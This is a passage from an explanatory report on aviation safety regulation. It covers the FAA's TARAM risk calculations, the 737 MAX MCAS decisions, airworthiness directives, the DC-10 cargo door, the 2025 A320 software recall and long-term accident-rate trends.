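The first term is the number of times the initial failure is expected to happen in the period. If the failure is equally likely at any age, this is the failure rate multiplied by the hours the fleet will fly in that period. The second term is the probability that a failure leads to a particular accident. Engineers usually calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in between, such as a short circuit starting a fire and the fire bringing down the aircraft.

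Engineers measure severity with an injury ratio, which is the number of deaths in past accidents of the same kind, fatal or not, divided by the number of people aboard. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives an example in which the ratio for an uncontrolled crash is 0.68. Fleet risk calculated with the injury ratio alone is measured in "weighted events", so an accident that kills half the people aboard counts as half an event. Multiplying by the number of people aboard converts this to expected deaths.

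Individual risk is the risk to one person aboard, per flight hour:

individual risk = failure rate × P(unsafe outcome | occurrence) × injury ratio

Engineers need both the risk per flight and the total risk over the fleet's remaining life. A hazard that adds very little risk to any one flight may still be likely to kill someone over decades of flying by a large fleet. In a small fleet close to retirement, the total risk can look acceptable even if each flight is dangerous, because so few flights remain.

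TARAM has five main measures. The table compares the guideline values in the 2011 handbook, as the National Academies reported them, with those in the revised draft. The FAA published the draft for comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from MARPA, a trade association of parts manufacturers.

| Measure | Use | 2011 guideline | Draft guideline |
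|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk if nobody acts | deciding whether the condition is unsafe | 0.02 weighted events for passenger fleets, 0.04 for others | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events if the aircraft hold fewer than 150 people |
| Individual risk if nobody acts | same | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | unchanged |
| Fleet risk over the next 90 days | ranking cases by urgency | none | none |
| Fleet risk until airlines finish the correction | setting the deadline | 3 deaths | 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events; 1 death or 0.0067 weighted events when preventing a second catastrophic airline accident |
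| Individual risk until airlines finish the correction | deciding whether to restrict or stop flights | 1 in a million per hour for urgent action, 1 in 100,000 to stop passenger flights | unchanged |

A fleet risk of 0.02 is roughly a one-in-fifty chance of one accident that kills everyone aboard during the fleet's remaining life. The 2011 handbook put the average risk to a passenger on a US airliner at around one in 100 million per flight hour, and the limit for individual risk is about ten times that. The board can still find a condition unsafe when the numbers are below the guidelines.

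### An invented example

Suppose that a component has failed three times in 6 million flight hours. The fleet has 500 aircraft, and each will fly 3,000 hours a year for another 20 years. Engineers think that one failure in 50 would cause an accident and that the accident would kill half the people aboard. All these figures are invented. The calculation goes like this:

1. The failure rate is 3 ÷ 6 million, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.
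2. The fleet has 500 × 3,000 × 20, or 30 million, hours left to fly.
3. The expected number of failures is 15.
4. Fleet risk is 15 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.15 weighted events.
5. Individual risk is 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.02 × 0.5, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Fleet risk is more than seven times the guideline of 0.02, although individual risk is a twentieth of its own guideline. The fleet accumulates 0.0075 weighted events a year, so it would reach the draft's limit of 0.02 for the correction period in about two years and eight months.

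For ten aircraft with three years left and a failure rate 40 times as high, individual risk would instead be twice its guideline, while fleet risk would be 0.018, just under the fleet guideline.

Three failures are a small sample. If failures happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true average then runs from 0.62 failures per 6 million hours, at which the chance of seeing three or more is 2.5 percent, to 8.77, at which the chance of seeing three or fewer is also 2.5 percent. Over that interval, fleet risk ranges from about 0.03 to 0.44.

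Even the low end of the range is above the guideline, so the uncertainty doesn't change the finding that the condition is unsafe. But it does change the deadline, because the fleet would reach the 0.02 limit in 11 months at the high end and in about 13 years at the low end.

The other inputs may be even less certain. If none of the three failures caused an accident, the probability that a failure causes one could still fall within a wide range. Even if it were 60 percent, there would be a 6 percent chance of three failures without an accident. The engineers' figure of 2 percent would therefore have to come almost entirely from tests, analysis and judgement.

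Sometimes engineers have no failures to count. If the true rate is λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. T hours without a failure therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/T. Showing a rate below one in a billion per hour would take about three billion hours without a failure, far more than flight testing can provide. The same arithmetic limits estimates of rare AI behaviour.

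For TARAM, however, the FAA wants a best estimate, so its engineers use 0.693/T, the rate at which the chance of having seen no failures is one half. This is less than a quarter of the 95 percent limit, so anyone who treats it as a safe upper bound will badly underestimate how high the true rate could be.

### Parts that wear out

The example assumed that an old component is no more likely to fail than a new one. This is reasonable for many electronic faults, but metal fatigue gets worse with use. Engineers usually describe it with a Weibull distribution, in which the share of parts that have failed by age t is:

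F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]

Here η is the characteristic life, the age by which 63 percent of parts have failed. The shape parameter, β, describes how the failure rate changes with age. β is 1 if the rate is constant, more than 1 if parts wear out, and less than 1 if they tend to fail early. The FAA uses a β of 4 for fatigue in aluminium structures.

The failure rate at age t is (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1). With a β of 4, it rises with the cube of age, so an aircraft with 30,000 flights has eight times the failure rate of one with 15,000. Engineers therefore can't multiply a single rate by the hours the whole fleet has left. They calculate the chance that each aircraft will fail in the next period, given that it has survived so far, and add up the results:

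expected failures = Σ [F(t + Δt) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

In this sum, t is an aircraft's current age and Δt is how much longer it will fly in the period.

To estimate η, engineers need to know which aircraft have failed, but they may have inspected only a few for cracks. They therefore count only damage large enough to cause an accident as a failure. An uninspected aircraft may have a small crack, but it hasn't crashed, so it counts as a survivor at its present age. If mechanics have found a crack, engineers add to the aircraft's age the number of flights the crack would have taken to reach the dangerous size.

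The FAA illustrates this with an invented cargo aircraft that develops cracks in the rear spar of its wing. Mechanics have found cracks in three aircraft, and engineers estimate that each could have made 5,000 more flights before an accident. The calculated characteristic life is 64,180 flights.

Engineers then multiply by the probability that nobody detects the crack in time. All three cracks in the example had caused visible fuel leaks, so the FAA put this probability at 0.05. According to the FAA, the true figure for cracks is usually very small, because mechanics have found almost all of them before an accident.

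That is a sound reading of history, but assuming that a particular fleet is typical can be dangerous. Boeing assumed that the MD-11's engine mounts would be inspected more often than UPS inspected them. A calculation based on Boeing's assumption would have underestimated the risk to UPS's aircraft, even with a perfect model of how cracks grow.

### How Europe sets deadlines

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on rule 21.A.3B of the EU's certification regulation includes a method for turning risk directly into a deadline. The method starts from the risk to one aircraft over its whole life.

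Suppose an aircraft flies 60,000 hours in its lifetime, and its risk of a catastrophe caused by a technical fault should be no more than one in 10 million per hour. Its allowed lifetime risk is then 0.006. The method reserves a quarter of this for periods when a known defect is awaiting correction, and assumes ten such periods. Each defect can therefore account for at most 0.00015, and the longest acceptable delay, in flight hours, is 0.00015 divided by the hourly risk of a catastrophe.

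| Risk of catastrophe per flight hour | Time to correct | Equivalent at 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,750 hours | 15 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 hours | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 150 hours | about 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 15 hours | time to return to base |

In the invented example, the risk of an accident is 10⁻⁸ per hour. If every such accident counted as a catastrophe, the formula would allow 15,000 hours, or five years. The FAA's fleet limit would allow two years and eight months.

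The two methods also treat fleet size differently. With 50 aircraft instead of 500, the FAA's fleet risk would be 0.015, below the guideline for mandatory action, though still high enough to go to the board. The European deadline would stay at five years, because the risk to each aircraft is the same. The FAA's approach directs effort where it is likely to save the most lives, while the European one gives people on rare aircraft types the same protection as everyone else. The FAA's separate limit on individual risk narrows this difference, but in this example it is too high to have an effect.

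Both methods depend on the same estimate of how often the fault will cause an accident.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false high reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

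On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that moves the stabiliser, and they landed safely. But their defect report left out that step. Including it might have warned the mechanics how serious the problem was. The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft as Flight 610. They countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control, and all 189 people aboard died.

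On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave airlines three days to change the flight manual. The new text listed the symptoms of a false sensor reading, without naming MCAS, and told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off its motor.

FAA engineers completed their TARAM analysis in early December. They estimated 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft if Boeing never corrected the design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which made the analysis public a year later, said the FAA had assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to an MCAS failure.

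The result was hundreds of times the guideline, so the FAA could not reasonably accept the design in the long term. It was harder to decide how long the fleet could fly before Boeing corrected the design. The agency reasoned that pilots who knew the procedure could control the risk while Boeing rewrote the software.

A rough calculation shows how a forecast of 15 accidents could seem to leave time for this. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the forecast amounted to one accident per 9,400 aircraft-years. An average of only about 340 aircraft were in service during the 19 weeks after the Lion Air crash, so at the forecast rate, the chance of another accident in that period was about 1 percent. With 170 people aboard, the expected number of deaths was about two, below the 2011 guideline of three. The European formula would have allowed more than a year for the correction.

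On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. A false sensor reading had again set off MCAS. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as the directive instructed, but the aircraft was going too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. The motor then came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

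China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and Europe followed on 12 March. The FAA waited until 13 March, when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested the two accidents were similar. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020. The revised software compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time they detect a high angle, and leaves pilots enough control to counteract it.

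The forecast was probably much too low, although an event with a forecast probability of 1 percent does sometimes happen. By the time of the Lion Air crash, the fleet had flown for fewer than 200 aircraft-years. At the forecast rate, the FAA should have expected at most about 0.02 accidents in that time, but there had been one. Pilots had since received new instructions, which was a reason to expect fewer accidents, but the instructions would have had to reduce the accident rate enormously for the forecast to be right.

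The assumption about pilots was the weakest part. MCAS had acted on a false reading on two known flights. One crew had lost control, and the other had needed help from a third pilot. During certification, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a similar failure in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

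The forecast is proportional to the share of crews who fail. If one crew in ten had failed instead of one in a hundred, the FAA would have forecast about 150 accidents, and the chance of another within 19 weeks would have been more than 10 percent. Nobody in December 2018 had good evidence for choosing one in a hundred over one in ten. Given that uncertainty and the risk of losing a second airliner full of passengers, the FAA should have grounded the fleet until Boeing corrected the software.

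### What reviewers criticised and the FAA changed

Congress ordered a review of TARAM after the crashes. The resulting 2022 report by the National Academies made 13 recommendations, with deadlines of 6 to 18 months, according to the aviation magazine FLYING.

The National Academies committee considered the basic formulas and the choice of risk measures reasonable, but it found that the FAA compared a single best estimate with the guideline and largely ignored the uncertainty in that estimate. Analysts sometimes tried different assumptions and showed the board the results, but the committee found no explicit guidance in the handbook or the order behind it on how to use that uncertainty in a decision.

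The FAA had only one recognised TARAM expert left after the engineer who developed the method retired. It had not updated the handbook since 2011, and the accident rates behind the guidelines dated from 2002 to 2006. According to the National Academies, the agency also had no agreements guaranteeing its analysts the data they needed from manufacturers and airlines, so getting the data could delay an analysis. Because only the Administrator can ground an aircraft, the committee thought it critical that the Administrator and senior staff know of and understand the results of an analysis like the one for the 737 MAX.

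A 2020 law requires the FAA to notify Congress of TARAM results after a fatal accident to an airliner with 30 or more seats, if the agency will probably need a directive to correct the design. The FAA revised its Monitor Safety/Analyze Data order in 2023 and has since amended it. Under the order, engineers should now carry out a sensitivity study when uncertainty is high, particularly if the consequences are severe or the risk exceeds two-thirds of the guideline. They do this by repeating the calculation with high and low values for an uncertain input.

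The draft handbook lists human reliability as one of the inputs to vary, which would have been the most important test of the 737 MAX estimate. It also tells engineers always to compare their results with the historical record. If the calculation implies that several accidents should already have happened and none has, they should look for an assumption that is too pessimistic. The comparison can also show that an estimate is too low, as it would have for the 737 MAX.

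The stricter limit for preventing a second catastrophic accident could matter even more. On the rough figures above, the 737 MAX fleet would have reached that limit, one expected death, after about two months, and three expected deaths after about six. Flight 302 crashed between those two dates. The stricter limit might have forced the FAA to restrict flights, because Boeing's new software wasn't ready. But the timing still depends on the assumed share of crews who would fail. If that share were one in ten, the fleet would have reached the limit in less than a week.

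These changes leave much to the engineer's judgment. The FAA recommends sensitivity studies but does not require them, and it advises against setting every uncertain input to its worst value at once because the result would be unrealistic. That advice makes sense when the inputs are independent, but one mistaken belief about pilots or maintenance can make several inputs too optimistic together. Varying them one at a time would then understate the danger.

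In one of the draft's examples, the estimated fleet risk depends heavily on a guess. Nine capacitors have short-circuited in the entertainment control units of a fictional airliner, and one has burned through its case. The engineer assumes that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrollable fire, which gives a fleet risk of 0.03, just above the guideline. But the assumption on the accompanying worksheet is one in four, which would make the fleet risk 0.15.

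The worksheet also gives 400 days as the time until the fleet reaches the limit for the period of correction. The draft's formula gives about 4,800 days, or 13 years. An independent reviewer should catch errors like these, but in this example would have no data to show whether one in 20 or one in four is closer to the truth.

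## Airworthiness directives

Once a review board finds a condition unsafe, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive (AD) ordering a correction across the whole fleet. An AD is binding on airlines, unlike a manufacturer's service bulletin.

Under Part 39 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA issues a directive when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that others built to the same type design probably have or will develop the same fault (eCFR, *Airworthiness Directives*, 2002). A product can be an aircraft, an engine, a propeller or an appliance, meaning equipment such as a computer.

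The second part of the test separates a fault in the design from a fault in one aircraft. If a loading truck dents a fuselage, the airline repairs the dent. But when a crack starts at a bolt hole in the design drawings, the FAA can order inspections of every aircraft of that type, because they all have the same hole.

Some worrying events don't meet the first requirement for a directive, that an unsafe condition exists. Flying's *FAA Advises Boeing 757 Freighter Operators to Evaluate Cargo Doors* reports that after a 757 freighter's main cargo door opened in flight, the FAA recommended tests of the door but did not require them, because it did not consider the problem an unsafe condition. The FAA was still investigating at the time.

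### What a directive contains

Directives follow a standard layout. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), which concerns a flight-control computer on the Airbus A320 family, is typical.

| Part of the directive | What the A320 directive specifies |
|---|---|
| Affected aircraft | listed models of the A319, A320 and A321, of which 2,007 were on the US register |
| Unsafe condition | a malfunction could move the elevators without a command and overload the aircraft's structure |
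| Required action | replace or modify the computer on about 550 of those aircraft, and do not refit the old version |
| Compliance time | before further flight |
| Permitted exception | up to three flights without passengers, to reach a place that can do the work |
| Alternative methods | a named FAA manager may approve them |

Engineers set the compliance time in days, flight hours or flights, based on the risk that would build up before the fleet is fixed. Anyone may propose a different deadline or method that provides an acceptable level of safety, but can't use it until the manager approves it.

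A directive still applies to an aircraft whose owner has altered the part it covers. If the alteration makes the ordered work impossible, the owner must request an alternative method and either show that the alteration removed the hazard or propose another way to deal with it. Many directives require mechanics to follow a manufacturer's bulletin, which then becomes legally binding except where it conflicts with the directive.

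If the FAA has to act before a permanent fix exists, it can order an interim action, such as repeated inspections or a change to the flight manual, and issue another directive when the final fix is ready. The 737 MAX directive of November 2018 was an interim action.

### Three routes to an order

The FAA normally publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and takes comments before issuing the final rule. It did this after badly adjusted cabin doors had jammed as their escape slides deployed. The fault could trap people in an evacuation but posed no danger on an ordinary flight, so there was time to consult. Airlines use the comments to raise practical problems. On another Airbus proposal, American and Delta asked the FAA to require compliance with the European directive instead of two Airbus bulletins (FAA, 2025).

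If the danger is more urgent, the FAA can issue a final rule first and take comments afterwards. US administrative law allows this when an agency has "good cause", for instance because waiting for comments would leave the public at risk.

The third and fastest route is an emergency directive, which the FAA sends directly to registered owners and operators and which binds each of them on receipt. The FAA issued the A320 directive on 28 November 2025, but it was not published in the Federal Register until 5 January 2026. It took effect on 6 January for anyone who had not already received it, and the FAA accepted comments until 19 February.

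The FAA was issuing about 250 directives a year in 2009, according to the *Airworthiness Directives Process Review* (2009) by the AD Compliance Review Team, a group of FAA, airline and manufacturer staff and independent consultants. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) seems to have issued a similar number more recently, between 260 and 300 a year. It appears to number its directives in sequence each year, and had reached 268 by 28 November 2025 and 134 by 8 July 2026. The American and European totals overlap because the FAA issues its own version of many European directives.

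### How a directive crosses borders

Airbus designs its aircraft under European oversight, so EASA acted first on the A320. Its Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E bound operators in the European Union and the other countries that participate in EASA. EASA notified the FAA under a bilateral agreement. The FAA itself determined that other aircraft of the same design were likely to have the fault, and it issued Emergency Directive 2025-24-51 the same day.

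The American order was quick to write because it required airlines to comply with the European one, with a few exceptions. It left out the A320-215 model because the FAA has never certified it. It also counted the compliance time from its own effective date and applied American rules to flights without passengers. Some countries, such as Australia, don't need this step because they automatically treat directives from the State of Design as binding.

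Borrowing another authority's text saves time but also copies its weaknesses. The FAA relied on Revision 01 of an Airbus alert to identify the affected aircraft. Airbus issued Revision 02 the next day to clarify which aircraft it meant, but the version of the FAA's directive published in the Federal Register in January still cited Revision 01.

### Records and enforcement

For each aircraft, US airlines must keep a record of every directive that applies, how and when they complied with it, and when any recurring work is next due. FAA inspectors check these records and sometimes the aircraft. Each flight in breach of a directive is a separate violation, so one missed inspection can lead to a large penalty. In March 2008 the FAA proposed to fine Southwest Airlines $10.2 million for flying Boeing 737s without required inspections for fuselage cracks. The airline settled for $7.5 million.

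The FAA then told its inspectors to check samples of directives at every airline. They reviewed 5,628 and found a compliance rate of 98 percent, according to the AD Compliance Review Team. That left roughly 110 with some problem.

A 2006 directive required airlines to inspect and secure bundles of wiring in the wheel wells of MD-80 airliners. Suspected breaches led airlines to cancel about 3,450 flights in late March and early April 2008. A review team found a few cases of noncompliance, but it also found poor workmanship, unclear instructions from the manufacturer, and differences in how inspectors and airlines interpreted those instructions.

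Airlines can fly with certain minor departures from the approved design, under maintenance programmes or lists of equipment that may be out of service. But inspectors can treat any departure from a directive as a violation, even if it doesn't affect safety. The team also learned that the FAA had at one point stopped approving alternative methods of complying with directives because of "perceived political concerns", although such methods could have resolved some of the disputes.

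Strict enforcement stops an airline from deciding for itself which parts of an order matter, but it works badly if the order includes steps that don't matter. The team recommended that manufacturers state the safety purpose of their instructions and identify the critical tasks. The 2025 A320 directive makes this distinction. If the instructions label some steps "Required for Compliance", mechanics must follow those steps exactly but can do the others by any accepted method.

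### The DC-10 cargo door

In 1972 the FAA relied on service bulletins to correct a dangerous cargo door on the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. The door opened outwards, so cabin pressure pushed it away from its frame and only the latches held it shut. An electric motor closed the four latches. A worker then moved an outside handle, which slid a pin behind each latch and closed a small vent. If a latch stopped short, its pin was meant to block the handle and keep the vent open, which would stop the aircraft from pressurising.

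On 12 June 1972, a worker at Detroit had trouble closing the rear cargo door of American Airlines Flight 96. The door came off at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. The cargo compartment lost pressure, and the higher pressure in the cabin above collapsed the floor onto the control cables for the tail and rear engine. The pilots had very limited control but landed safely at Detroit. Eleven of the 67 people aboard had minor injuries.

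The latches had stopped about a fifth of an inch short, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report. American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973). Tests at the manufacturer showed that about 120 pounds of force on the handle could bend the mechanism enough to close the vent with the pins out of place. The bending probably tripped a switch that indicated to the pilots that the door was safe, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972).

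Three airlines had already reported that latch motors were failing to work the doors. Thirteen days before the accident, McDonnell Douglas had recommended thicker wiring to give the motors more power, but its bulletin described the problem as a cause of flight delays. American Airlines had not installed the wiring and was not legally required to.

On 6 July the NTSB asked the FAA to require a lock that made it physically impossible to close the handle unless the pins were in place, and vents between the cabin and the cargo compartment so that losing a door would not make the floor collapse.

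The FAA could have ordered such changes, since the regulation of the time, reproduced in the guide *Airworthiness Directives*, already contained the two-part test. The agency's western office had begun preparing a directive, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009). But the FAA's administrator and the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division talked and agreed that a directive wasn't necessary, and McDonnell Douglas issued bulletins instead. An engineer at Convair, which built the DC-10's fuselage, predicted in an internal memo that June that more doors would open in flight and that this would usually destroy the aircraft.

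On 3 March 1974, about ten minutes after a Turkish Airlines DC-10 took off from Paris for London, air traffic controllers saw its radar return split in two, according to *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines*, a summary by the BEA, France's accident investigator. One of the returns was the rear cargo door. The aircraft crashed in the forest of Ermenonville, killing all 346 people aboard. It had made only 1,537 flights, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10 TC-JAV, Sunday 3 March 1974*.

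The aircraft lacked a support plate that would have stopped anyone from forcing the handle shut. Service Bulletin 52-37 had specified the plate, the one part designed to prevent a repeat of the Windsor accident. According to *Conclusions TC-JAV* (2008), a transcript of the French inquiry's findings, the aircraft still met all national and international requirements. A DC-10 could therefore legally carry passengers without the plate.

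A directive might not have saved this aircraft by itself. McDonnell Douglas had recorded that its workers fitted the plate before delivery, and the airline might have trusted that record under a directive too. The door also had a small window for checking the pins, but nobody looked through it before the flight. The redesigned lock that the NTSB wanted would have protected the aircraft much better, because it did not depend on a worker remembering to look. Without a legal order, McDonnell Douglas could choose a cheaper remedy and airlines could choose when to apply it.

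The FAA issued a directive three days after the crash, which killed 346 people. Before it could fly again, every DC-10 needed the inspection windows, warning notices and door checks in a bulletin dated 19 June 1972, according to the FAA's *74-08-04 McDonnell Douglas* (1975). The manufacturer had written those instructions a week after the Windsor accident, but they did not become compulsory for another 20 months.

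Even then, the first directive was inadequate. The NTSB (1974) inspected several modified DC-10s and found the pins hard to see through the window, even with a flashlight. It asked for a better lock and window. Later that year the FAA (1974) ordered further changes to the door's wiring and markings, and by December 1975 it had amended the first directive four times.

### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark in smooth air when the nose of the Airbus A320 suddenly dropped. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the path within four or five seconds, and the aircraft lost only about 100 feet. But the movement injured 18 passengers and four flight attendants, none seriously, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

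The NTSB opened an investigation the next day. JetBlue used the aircraft's flight data to trace the fault to one of its two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. These turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the elevators, which pitch the nose up and down, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. If one computer fails, the other can take over. By 5 November mechanics had replaced the faulty unit and the aircraft was flying again, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025).

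If the inquiry had ended there, only one aircraft would have been fixed. JetBlue also sent the FAA a service difficulty report, and on 7 November the NTSB said the drop had probably happened as control passed from one ELAC to the other, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026). Investigators had the ELACs examined at a French factory owned by Thales, their manufacturer. Meanwhile, Airbus studied the design and began to suspect software version L104.

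On Friday 28 November, Airbus sent operators an eight-page alert, and EASA and the FAA issued their emergency directives. Airlines had to remove L104 from affected aircraft before their next flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, roughly half the A320 family in service. The others could keep flying, so the type as a whole was not grounded (ch-aviation, 2025).

For most aircraft, mechanics loaded the previous software version, L103+, from a portable device that they connected in the cockpit, which Airbus estimated would take three hours per aircraft. Some older aircraft, initially estimated at 1,000, needed a different computer. Within a day, Airbus was telling airlines that the number was smaller, according to Reuters' *Airbus eases estimate of A320 recall impact, sources say* (2025).

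Finding the affected aircraft was harder than changing the software. The alert listed configurations without serial numbers, and Airbus lacked up-to-date information on which version each aircraft was running, according to Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025). Airlines had to identify the affected aircraft from their own records. American first identified about 340 of its 480 aircraft as affected but expected the true number to be lower, according to Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320*. At least one large airline also ran short of the devices used to load the software.

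By Sunday evening JetBlue expected to have 137 of its 150 affected aircraft ready the next day. EasyJet and Wizz Air finished over the weekend without cancelling any flights, while the Colombian airline Avianca stopped selling tickets for dates up to 8 December. On Monday 1 December Airbus (2025) announced that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work.

The FAA estimated the labour at $255 per aircraft, or about $140,000 for the 550 in the United States. At the same rate, the work on 6,000 aircraft would have cost about $1.5 million. These figures leave out delays, cancelled flights and new computers, for which the FAA had no price. Most of the fleet still had a quick, cheap fix because a usable earlier version of the software existed.

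### The solar-radiation explanation

On the day of the alert, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls needed. A high-energy particle that passes through a memory chip can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, which engineers call a single-event upset. Software can limit the damage by comparing several copies of a value or rejecting an implausible one, so one version of the software may be more vulnerable than another on the same chip.

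Specialists soon questioned whether the sun was responsible. Clive Dyer, a radiation expert at the University of Surrey, said solar activity had been normal that day and suspected a cosmic ray from outside the solar system, according to Newser's *Cosmic Ray From Distant Star Suspected in Jet Emergency*. The aviation newsletter Visual Approach also disputed the solar-flare account, noting that the visible flare matters less than the high-energy protons, which can arrive hours or days later. A strong solar storm did raise error rates in aircraft memory, according to the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, but that was in November, after the JetBlue flight.

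Accident investigators have published less about the cause than Airbus has. The NTSB's preliminary text, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), describes a "concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor and doesn't mention radiation. The BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* repeats the early view that the drop probably happened during a switch between computers. EASA's directives list an ELAC malfunction as a possible factor. The NTSB's investigation was still open in January 2026.

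These accounts may be compatible, because a particle could have corrupted a value that the software then handled badly before the computers switched over. But the switchover itself may be the problem. Injured passengers have sued JetBlue and Airbus, claiming that the airline knew of a recurring autopilot fault during switchovers across the fleet, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. No court had tested that claim when the article appeared.

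EASA and the FAA therefore ordered changes to thousands of aircraft based on one event and an unproven explanation. This was sensible because the fault could, in the worst case, have broken an airliner apart, and most airlines could remove the suspect software in a few hours. If L104 mishandles corrupted data, removing it helps whether the particle came from the sun or a distant star. But if the fault lies elsewhere, the fleet may still have it, as the Comets did after their 60 modifications, so the investigation still matters even though the airlines have carried out the directive.

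### New faults, replacements and late deadlines

A fix can create a new hazard. After the loss of Air France flight 447, EASA ordered airlines to replace many of the speed probes on Airbus A330s. Within weeks it had to order checks on some of the approved replacements, because a loose fitting could let air leak out and cause another false speed reading. The A320's L104 software was also a recent update, and airlines had to go back to the version it was meant to replace.

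Returning to an older software version may bring back a fault that the newer one corrected, so airlines could not load just any ELAC software they had used before. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) warns operators that two earlier directives, from 2018 and 2022, also restrict which parts they may install.

That directive, issued on 8 July 2026, replaced the emergency order of the previous November. EASA had published a draft in April and given the public two weeks to comment, a step it had skipped in the emergency. The new directive kept the original requirement but identified the affected computers by part number, allowed airlines to use suitable later versions as well as L103+, and gave them seven days to amend their flight manuals. EASA had to write the first order in a hurry, and used the following months to correct its details. The FAA likewise replaced its first emergency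 order after the MD-11 crash.

An airworthiness directive can fail to prevent an accident if it gives airlines too long to comply. In 1987 a cargo door came partly open on a Pan Am Boeing 747. The following year the FAA ordered airlines to strengthen the door locks on 747s but gave them 18 to 24 months. United Airlines had not yet modified one of its 747s when the plane's cargo door tore off near Hawaii on 24 February 1989, and nine passengers died. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-122*, a faulty switch and a short circuit had probably caused the latches to open, and the locks were too weak to stop them. The NTSB cited the lack of timely action by Boeing and the FAA as a contributing factor. After the accident, the FAA cut the deadline to 30 days.

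## What the system has achieved, and the conditions it depends on

Despite late directives and missed warnings, flying on an airliner has become far safer. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings on commercial flights between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated these rates, which include deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents, according to MIT News' *Study*. Barnett prefers deaths per boarding to deaths per mile because it measures the risk a passenger faces when boarding a flight.

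| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Single years are a poor guide. According to an MIT News report on an earlier version of Barnett's figures, 12 people died in 2017 and 473 in 2018, so he recommends looking at a decade at a time.

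The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board in 2025, both above the five-year average. Two crashes, Air India flight 171 and the Washington collision, caused more than three-quarters of those deaths. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* lists only four fatal accidents for the same year because it covers a different set of flights. The fatal accident rate has still fallen over the longer term, from one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, by IATA's count.

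### How much of the fall comes from learning

The best-known claim about the effect of learning concerns the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a voluntary group that includes the FAA, NASA, manufacturers, airlines and unions. They formed it in 1997, after 13 major fatal accidents at US airlines killed 841 people in 30 months. It aimed to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years. Higgins reports in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that the members agreed airlines would not compete on safety.

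CAST began with the types of accident that killed the most people. Its first team took ten crashes in which crews had flown a working aircraft into the ground, reconstructed each one step by step, and listed 106 measures that might have helped. A second team dropped the measures that were too weak, too expensive or impractical. CAST then repeated the process for other types of accident.

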